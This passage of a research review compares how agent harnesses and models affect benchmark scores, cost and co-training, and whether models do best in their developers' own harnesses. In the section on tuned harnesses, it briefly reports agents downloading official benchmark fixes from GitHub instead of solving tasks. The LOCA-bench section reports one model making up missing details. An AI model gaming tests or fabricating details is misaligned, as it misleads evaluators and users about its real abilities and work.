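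Kimi K3, by contrast, often sent edit requests with a required part missing. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 Kimi runs for this reason. In one of them, Kimi had finished its design but had not yet written any code. The same design passed in PI and in another harness, openJiuwen. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. An interaction between model and harness can therefore come from something as small as a time limit or a stopping rule.

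### Leaderboards and large benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, the researchers compared a harness made for that kind of task with their own generalist harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized harness, SWE-agent, beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons.

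Zhang and colleagues cite some of the leaderboard's widest gaps on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness. For GPT-5 the figures were 46% and 12%, and for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points.

These gaps are much wider than the differences between models in most published comparisons. But SWE-agent was designed for software repairs, while the generalist harness makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. The gaps show how much a developer can lose by using an unsuitable harness, but they are little help in choosing between two harnesses designed for programming.

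Gundlach and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard, covering 18 models, to compare the cost of reaching a given score in different harnesses. In the most extreme case, the same accuracy cost about 100 times less in a specialized harness than in the generalist one. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of progress. However, each side of the comparison pools many models, so the cheapest way to reach a score may use a different model in each harness.

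Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores the model and the harness each account for. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and price alone, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the harness improved the predictions more than adding the model did.

This result concerns performance at a given price. Better models tend to cost more, so the comparison probably understates the models' effect. Most of the harnesses were also used on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good harness from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for this, but call their analysis a first pass and warn that the results depend on the generalist harness they used as a baseline.

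In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques applied after training, including harnesses, improved results as much as training with 10 to 100 times more compute would have.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more uniform comparison. It tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, both open-source harnesses.

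Qwen's 39.2-point gap comes from its poor results with two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot. Without them, its best and worst scores are 6.8 points apart. The figures for the other models also overstate the typical difference, because the best and worst of seven harnesses will be further apart than two picked at random, and each combination ran only once. Averaged over all models and tasks, the top five harnesses scored within 1 point of one another.

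Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves results. They chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then tested those choices on another set. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost unchanged. So the fit between a model and a harness carries over to new tasks, but the gain on this benchmark was small.

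### Comparisons that find small differences

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the agents solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. With MiniMax M2.5, they solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two.

The harnesses failed in different ways, and these differences were similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when the agent was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its allowed turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences may matter to users even when the success rates match, because a wrong answer that looks finished takes longer to catch than a reported failure.

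Results were similar in investment banking. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks written by bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The tasks take a person five hours on average. The researchers ran two models in the same three harnesses, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 met between 52.9% and 53.2% of the weighted grading criteria, depending on the harness, and GPT-5.2 met between 54.5% and 56.7%. The Goose harness had the highest score with GPT-5.2 and the lowest with Claude.

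Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired SWE-bench Pro and ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in the new version. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | mini-SWE-agent | PI | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

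The harness made almost no difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling solved far fewer tasks in PI than in the other two harnesses.

Dan and colleagues also split the variance, but in individual results, where each task counts as solved or failed. Task difficulty accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

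These percentages are small because most of the variation is between tasks and between attempts. Averaging over many tasks removes most of that variation, so the percentages cannot be compared directly with the 88% from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Leaving out the variation between tasks and the unexplained variation makes the two splits more comparable. The model then accounts for about 80% of what is left, the interaction between model and harness for 11% and the harness for 9%. The two experiments therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Dan and colleagues compared three working harnesses and models of clearly different strength, while Zhang and colleagues compared nearly tied models and included a deliberately basic harness.

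Scores also vary when the same model runs again in the same harness. Of these three groups, only Lau and colleagues repeated the whole test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then reran many of the combinations as a baseline for comparison.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison. Switching to a different harness also changed 13%, and switching to a different model changed 26%. A model also edited much the same files in different harnesses. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs in the same harness scored 0.80, two runs in different harnesses scored 0.79, and runs with different models scored 0.74.

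Liu and Han also ran four of the models on about 445 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, differed by only 0.2 points.

There were exceptions here too. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When Qwen reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits their explanation but could be due to chance. With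 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

### Why the results disagree

The measured effect of changing the harness depends heavily on which harnesses are in the sample. One bad harness, or one badly connected to the benchmark, can make the effect look large. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The scores of five harnesses in that experiment spanned 27.4 points, but some of that gap may come from how they were connected. Liu and Han also cite the earlier version of Harness-Bench, in which the scores of six harnesses spanned 23.8 points. In the current version, the averages of seven harnesses span 6.6 points.

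The large effects are still real, since a developer can easily end up with a basic harness, or one that suits the model poorly, and lose tasks because of it. But how much a developer can gain from changing the harness depends on the one they already have. Fixing a harness that cuts off a model's replies may gain many points, while replacing one well-built harness with another will usually gain few.

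Another problem with leaderboards is that models and harnesses are not paired at random. Teams decide which models to try in their harness, tune it for those models and submit the results they like. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex. But people had also put different amounts of work into the two harnesses, and OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from public results which parts of a harness cause such gaps.

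Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of harness matters more on longer tasks, which give a harness more chances to help or hurt, although the study was not designed to test this. On a benchmark with a 40-minute limit per task, Claude Opus 5's scores varied by about 11 points across harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, which allows eight hours, they varied by 27. For GPT-6 Astra, the spread grew from about 5 points to 11. Terminal-Bench 4 has fewer tasks and gives no partial credit, so chance probably contributes to the larger spread.

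A small context window has a similar effect. In Lewis's experiment, trimming old tool results greatly increased the number of repairs when the window was small. It barely changed the number when the window was large, although agents still did somewhat better on another benchmark, FeatureBench. Most newer comparisons use models with large windows, so they don't measure what a harness contributes when the window is small.

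Easy tasks can hide a harness's effect. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a better harness could have added only a few points. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, while Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 and Inkling 21 to 32, depending on the harness. But easy tasks can't fully explain the small effects. Most of the models that Liu and Han tested failed about half or more of the 45 hardest tasks, and still no harness led consistently.

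Small experiments often can't show whether the effect of changing the harness is large or small. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. The largest gap that Vats and Golev found was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one. The evidence for small effects therefore rests mainly on the larger experiments.

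A single run can also mislead on a large set of tasks. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a gap that, taken alone, would be statistically significant by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

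Some harnesses do well on a benchmark because people tuned them to it, as LangChain did with its coding agent. Kapoor and colleagues found a worse case in a harness made for a customer-service benchmark. The harness's prompt included actual test questions as worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they left that harness out of their analysis.

Internet access can have the same effect, because the official fixes for many benchmark tasks are public. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official fix on 351 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

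Harnesses differ in the web tools they offer, so when agents have internet access, a comparison of harnesses may partly measure how easily each agent can find the answers online. The 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was measured on the original SWE-bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. The gap would be worth measuring again on the repaired version, though nobody has shown that copying or faulty tasks caused any of it.

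### Cost

Even when two harnesses solve the same number of tasks, one may use far more tokens. Vats and Golev report the largest difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the agents used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax M2.5. Both counts include tokens spent on failed attempts. OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns, so nearly all of the gap comes from using more tokens per turn.

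The count for Goose looks too low, though. Goose solved 48% of the tasks, so 28,000 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 per turn over 18 turns. The instructions and tool list that a harness resends each turn take up 800 tokens even in mini-SWE-agent, the leanest harness that Liu and Han tested. Goose's total therefore probably omits some tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio reliable. Even if the counts were correct, a 40-fold difference in tokens would not mean a 40-fold difference in price, because cached tokens cost much less.

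Liu and Han calculated costs from each provider's prices, including the discount for cached text, and found smaller gaps. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode. Claude Code was not clearly better, solving 41 tasks in 90 attempts to OpenCode's 36.

In the experiment, token use depended on the length of the instructions and tool list, how much history the harness kept, and how many steps the model took. Claude Code's instructions and tools take up 16,600 tokens, about 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent's. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses. The model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent resends the full history at each step without ever shortening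 it.

Adding features to a harness can also lower costs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, moving from the minimal to the full harness cut the cost of running GPT-5.4 by about a third, from $34 to $23, but raised the cost of running GLM-5.1 by 71%, from about $12.50 to $21.40. Both models solved more tasks with the full harness.

The harness can also affect how long a task takes. On the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and nearly 30 in OpenHands, where it scored slightly lower. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two harnesses took almost exactly the same time.

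Kapoor and colleagues illustrate how harnesses affect cost with two web-browsing agents whose scores were 2 points apart. One used GPT-5 and cost $171 to test, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 and cost $1,577. The ninefold gap therefore reflects the models and their prices as well as the harnesses.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner example because they ran the same model in two harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in PI at $4.66 per task. In a harness from DeepSeek, it solved 52% at $19.94 per task, and the harness called the model more than four times as often. PI's low cost did not carry over to Claude Opus 5, which solved only 30% of the tasks in PI at $20.28 per task.

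## Does a model work best in its own developer's harness?

A model sometimes works best in its own developer's harness. Claude models have done much better in Claude Code than in some other harnesses, but good neutral harnesses often score within a few points of Claude Code. GPT models show little sign of doing better in Codex than in other harnesses. Still, a company that makes both the model and the harness can change the model to suit the harness, which other harness builders cannot do.

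### Training a model inside a harness

Co-training means training a model in the harness it will later use, while also adjusting the harness to the model. According to Chua in *How I think about Codex*, OpenAI's Codex models learn tool use, compaction and repeated checking this way before the product ships.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a common version called GRPO, with 16 attempts per task. Each attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training signal for an attempt is its advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation taken over all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation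 about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that task.

Training needs a record of the exact tokens the model produced, and commercial harnesses don't supply one. Some are closed programs that outsiders can't modify. Polar instead places a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the harness and the model. The harness sends its usual request, as if to Anthropic or OpenAI. The proxy translates the request, passes it to the model in training, records the tokens and their probabilities, and returns the reply in the format the harness expects.

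Polar then joins the recorded calls into longer training examples. It marks the text that came from the harness so that the model is trained only on tokens it generated. When the harness compacts the history or starts a subagent, Polar begins a separate example, because the new text doesn't continue the old.

Xu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in each of four harnesses on 293 practice tasks. They then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

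| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and ways of working, which the model had to learn. Qwen Code is the model's native harness, so there was less left to learn. But familiarity doesn't fully explain the gains, because the model gained more in Pi, a neutral harness, than in Claude Code, even though it started with a higher score in Pi. Training made up for much of the bad fit with Codex, but Codex remained the worst of the four harnesses for this model.

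Polar's code is public, so anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can train the model inside Claude Code or Codex. But outsiders can't train Claude or GPT inside their own harnesses.

### Do the gains carry over to other harnesses?

Co-training gives a developer a lasting edge only if what the model learns works better in the developer's harness than in others. Several experiments with small models suggest this can happen. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less.

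*CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing training data. The researchers alternated between improving a harness and training Qwen3.5-9B, and kept a change only if it helped on 102 test tasks. When they trained the model on 149 to 308 successful attempts per round, collected from many candidate versions of the harness, none of the resulting models was good enough to keep. When they used only 30 to 50 attempts per round, all from the harness version they had adopted, the model solved six more tasks. Scores varied by about two tasks between identical runs, so the gain is modest.

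A harness can also become outdated as models change. *JoMoHa* (2026) reports that adding an old harness lowered one model version's success rate on simulated household tasks by 4 percentage points and a later version's by 17. In one task, the later version finished in 14 turns without the added harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it. Even without the harness, the later version succeeded on only 48.0% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for the earlier version, so the growing mismatch explains only part of its poor performance with the harness.

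*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) offers a way to think about these results. A model's score is the ceiling that the harness allows, minus a penalty for how badly the model's habits fit that harness:

score = *C*(*H*) − *M*(θ, *H*)

Here *H* is the harness and θ is the model's weights. Training in a fixed harness can only reduce the mismatch *M*, while switching to a new harness can change both *M* and the ceiling *C*. In one experiment on small web tasks, a harness that let the agent send clicks in batches raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch about ten times as much, so the score fell. After more training, the model adapted and did better than one that had kept training in the original harness.

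A developer's ability to retrain its model for a new harness is probably the best argument for an edge that outsiders can't copy. If a new harness lowered the score at first, someone who couldn't retrain the model would discard it, while the developer could keep it and get a higher score after retraining.

But developers can train a model to depend less on any one harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in a single harness may learn to rely on that harness's conventions, such as the order in which it arranges the history, instead of learning how to solve the task. The developers therefore trained their model in several harnesses. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the idea more systematically and found that training across varied harnesses improved results in harnesses the models had never used, and worked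 better than training in one complex commercial-style harness. Developers that sell their models to other companies have a good reason to train across several harnesses, since those customers use other harnesses.

### Edit formats

OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement. A patch that changes a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds lists the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus sign, usually with some unchanged lines to show where the edit belongs. With string replacement, the model supplies the exact old text and the new text, and the harness replaces one with the other. Either kind of edit can fail if the model miscopies the old text.

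A model can usually use an unfamiliar format or tool, but it has had less training with it and may make more mistakes. *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models* (Cursor, 2025) explains that Codex models are trained with few tools and learn to do most things through the command line. In Cursor's editor, a Codex model that had trouble with an edit sometimes wrote a Python script to change the file instead of using the editing tool. Cursor renamed its tools to resemble familiar commands and instructed the model to prefer these tools.

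This kind of knowledge gives a developer only a small lead. OpenAI worked with Cursor on the changes, and an outsider can offer each model the format it was trained on. Strong models may not need much help. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, so that Claude Opus 5 had to edit files by other means, the number of hard repairs it solved out of 45 changed by at most one.

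### Reasoning traces

Developers have more control over reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a task before acting. OpenAI's reasoning models write these between tool calls. An outside harness can send the traces back with the next call so that the model can continue its earlier plan, but OpenAI sometimes encrypts them, so the harness can pass them along but not read them.

In Cursor's internal tests, dropping the reasoning traces lowered GPT-5-Codex's performance by 30%. Without them, the model had to work out again why it had taken earlier steps, and it often lost track of its goals or repeated work. OpenAI reported a drop of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. Cursor attributes the gap to Codex depending more heavily on its earlier reasoning. But the models and the tests both differ, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from Codex's special training.

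A builder can avoid the loss by returning the traces, and Cursor added an alert for when its software fails to return them. Encryption is a more lasting disadvantage, because the builder can't read the reasoning to find out why an agent failed or write its own summary of it during compaction. OpenAI could also change the terms of access, which would affect every outside harness that relies on that access.

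### Evidence for a home advantage

The largest published gap comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team first reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's own neutral harness. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, they checked the result, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported a score of 78%.

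Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47%. But Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95% after the team corrected its grading and removed one impossible task. The harness didn't cause that increase, so 78% is the figure to compare with 42%.

The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation fits all four results very well. Sonnet 4 belongs to the older generation, yet it gained 14 points in Claude Code, close to Sonnet 4.5's 18. It was also weaker than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so if detailed instructions mainly hinder strong models, Opus 4.1 should have gained more than Sonnet 4 from the switch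 to Claude Code, but its score fell.

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it also tests other companies' models in Claude Code and Codex. Its 67 office tasks, such as compiling a spreadsheet or checking a contract, involve documents in ten languages. It covers eight models in four harnesses and gives partial credit, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows five of the models.

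| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.853 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.783 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.225 lower in Codex than in Claude Code, while GLM-5.1's scores differed by at most 0.009 across the four harnesses. The two Claude models averaged about 0.2 higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and the six models from other developers averaged about 0.02 higher. Claude Code may therefore be a slightly better harness for these tasks, but most of the gap is specific to Claude.

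Claude doesn't necessarily need its native harness. Opus 4.7 did as well in Hermes, a neutral harness, as in Claude Code, so its main problem was with Codex. Opus 4.8, however, did clearly better in Claude Code than in any alternative. GPT-5.5 showed no advantage in Codex, its own developer's harness. It scored higher in Hermes, and the model that did best in Codex was GLM-5.2, from a different company.

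These scores come from the best of up to three runs, so small differences are unreliable. Taking the best of three attempts at each task instead shrinks Opus 4.8's gap between Claude Code and Codex from 0.225 to 0.141. Opus 4.8 could therefore avoid some of its failures in Codex on another try.

### Evidence against a home advantage

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own harnesses with the developers'. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in its own Triframe harness. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

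METR then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results to see how often the ranking changes. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The records show that the commercial harnesses suited the tests poorly in some ways. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered to do more work for a user, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan after finding that the plan had produced a poor solution. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check the agent's work as it goes, while METR's agents worked alone.

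To check whether the test was unfair, METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, but the time horizon barely changed. METR's versions of the two commercial harnesses still had some minor flaws, and it did not test GPT-5-Codex, the model that OpenAI trained for Codex. METR's researcher doubted that this model would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about Claude Code than about co-training at OpenAI.

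*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. Some were repairs to a company's own code, and the others were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Each model attempted every task twice in its native harness and twice in deepagents, a neutral harness.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its native harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its native harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to +6.9). These results rule out a very large average advantage for the native harness on these tasks, but a 5-point advantage is within both intervals.

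The average for Opus 4.8 also combines opposite results on two kinds of task. In its native harness, the model scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 code repairs but 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. Weighted by number of tasks, these give the overall difference of about −1.25 points. Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both harnesses and showed no clear difference on the repairs.

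The native harnesses were faster. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, while the native harness did so once. The grader checked whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished runs passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have made the native harness look better. Deepagents also appeared to cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8, although missing usage records could reverse this result. With GPT-5.5, for which the records were nearly complete, it cost about 1.2 times as much.

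In one test, a model did worse in its own developer's harness than in a simple loop. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on tasks that require searching through large amounts of information, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages. With about 128,000 tokens to search, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of the tasks in the simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness. The harness encouraged the model to start many subagents, but the model sometimes failed to give them the tools they needed. The model then had to redo the work with less room left in its context window, and it sometimes made up the missing details.

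The same experiment also provides some evidence for a native advantage. Zeng and colleagues tested two versions of programmatic tool calling. Their own raised Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, while Anthropic's raised it to 49.3%. Anthropic has not published the details of its version, but Zeng and colleagues think it more closely matches the harness used in Claude's training. There were only 75 tasks at this length, so chance could explain either the drop in Claude Agent or the difference between the two versions.

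### Weighing the two sides

Three of these tests used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's harness scored 36 points higher than CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, about the same as a simple ReAct loop in METR's test, and 7 points lower than a ReAct loop on LOCA-bench. If training had made the model strongly dependent on Anthropic's harness, the ReAct loops should have done badly too. CORE-Agent was probably a poor harness for this model, but the tasks also differ, so the three results can't settle the question.

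Two studies of newer models also suggest any advantage is limited. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode on 391 software repairs. The 90% confidence intervals ran from about 0 to 4 points, and the lead was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the 45 hardest repairs, Claude Code had no lead. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the three other harnesses.

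*Finding the Right Fit*, by Li and colleagues, compared harnesses on three benchmarks and found different results for the two leading companies' models. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of the benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but was 7.9 points behind OpenHands on the third, Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was 2.2 to 4.8 points behind the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on all three.

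Comparing a native harness with the best of four others is a hard test, because the best of the four may have come out ahead partly by luck. Against the average of the four, Claude Code led by roughly 5 to 8 points on every benchmark, while Codex ranged from about half a point behind to 2 points ahead. Each combination ran only once per task, but the pattern agrees with *PolyWorkBench*. For Claude, the native harness seems safer than an arbitrary alternative, though someone who tests several harnesses can often match it. For GPT models, there is less reason to expect an advantage from the native harness.

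These experiments don't measure the full value of co-training, because they compare harnesses only after training has finished. Nobody outside the labs can test the same model trained without its harness. Practice in Codex might make a GPT model better at using tools in every harness, in which case a comparison of harnesses would show no difference even though co-training had improved the model. The small gaps are evidence against strong lock-in, but co-training may still be useful.

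### Could co-training concentrate the industry?

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that harnesses will help the largest AI companies pull further ahead. They give three reasons. Harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would reward companies that spend more on training. Good harnesses may also become expensive as companies use more computing power to design and run them. Co-training could give a company such as Anthropic an advantage that outsiders would struggle to reproduce.

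If this happens, a new version of Claude could perform worse in other companies' harnesses even as it improves in Anthropic's. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's power to favor its own apps in its App Store. The CORE-Bench team similarly argues that developers have a "systematic advantage" and could regain influence over products built on their models.

Gundlach and colleagues also give the opposing case, that good harnesses could help cheap models compete with expensive ones if the harnesses are cheap to make. They consider concentration more likely, but acknowledge that their data can't show that harnesses complement spending on training or that Anthropic already benefits from co-training. They note that Claude models perform exceptionally well in Claude Code, but this observation comes from CORE-Bench, so it isn't independent evidence for the 36-point gap.

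The evidence on whether harnesses favor expensive models is mixed. In *LOCA-bench*, a tool for saving notes raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 44.0% but lowered that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, from 10.7% to 8.0%. Programmatic tool calling did not widen the gap. From the same baselines, it raised GPT-5.2 by about 11 points, to 49.3%, and DeepSeek by about 13, to 24.0%.

So far, the results don't show the kind of lock-in the conjecture requires. METR's simple loop performed about as well as Claude Code, and OpenAI helped Cursor adapt its harness to Codex models. But a company could later make its models less compatible with other harnesses. Early signs would be a new model that does better than its predecessor in its native harness but worse in several good neutral ones, or new limits on returning reasoning traces.

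### What this means for outside evaluators

Evaluators worry about weak elicitation, or failing to get a model to show its full ability. If a safety test uses a poor harness, a model may appear unable to do something dangerous when it only needed better tools or instructions. Labs know more than outside evaluators about how they trained their models, so outside evaluators might underestimate every model they test.

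METR's result makes this less worrying for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Using the developers' harnesses would not have clearly lengthened the time horizons it measured for these models, and earlier checks on several other models suggested the same. But METR's main comparison used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, the harnesses in which preliminary results suggested each model did better. An evaluator who uses a single harness for every model may lose more performance relative to the developers' harnesses.

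*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) offers broader evidence that an outsider can usually reproduce a developer's official result, at least in programming. The researchers built a simple harness and adapted its tools to the habits each family of models had learned in training, without tuning it to particular tasks. In 61 of 66 comparisons across four programming benchmarks, the models matched or beat their developers' published scores, within the margin of error. But developers may privately get better results than they publish.

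The CORE-Bench case shows how badly elicitation can fail even when careful people run the tests. An independent team reported a score of 42% for a model that could reach 78% in another harness, and learned of the higher score only because someone contacted the team. The grading was also too strict, but they noticed this only when a strong agent began giving correct answers that the benchmark's designers had not expected.

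Running the native harness as a check would have caught the first problem, but it may not be enough to find a model's maximum ability. For that, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing several harnesses and reporting the best result. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.7% in Anthropic's full harness and 49.3% in a simple loop with Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, so an evaluator who ran only the full harness would have recorded little more than half the score the model could reach.

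## How do companies build and tune a harness over time?

Companies tune a harness by changing it, measuring the result and keeping the changes that help. They repeat much of this work for each new model, because models differ in how they interpret instructions and in the mistakes they make. One of the fullest accounts comes from Cursor, whose code editor includes an agent that works with models from several developers. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe weeks of work on each new model and steady small gains, with only an occasional large one.

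### Tuning for a new model

The cycle starts before the model's public release, when the developer gives Cursor early access. Cursor's engineers begin with the harness they use for the most similar existing model. They run offline tests, which use fixed tasks and no real users, to find where the new model makes mistakes. Cursor's staff also use the agent in their own work and report problems. The engineers adjust the harness and retest until they are willing to release the model with it.

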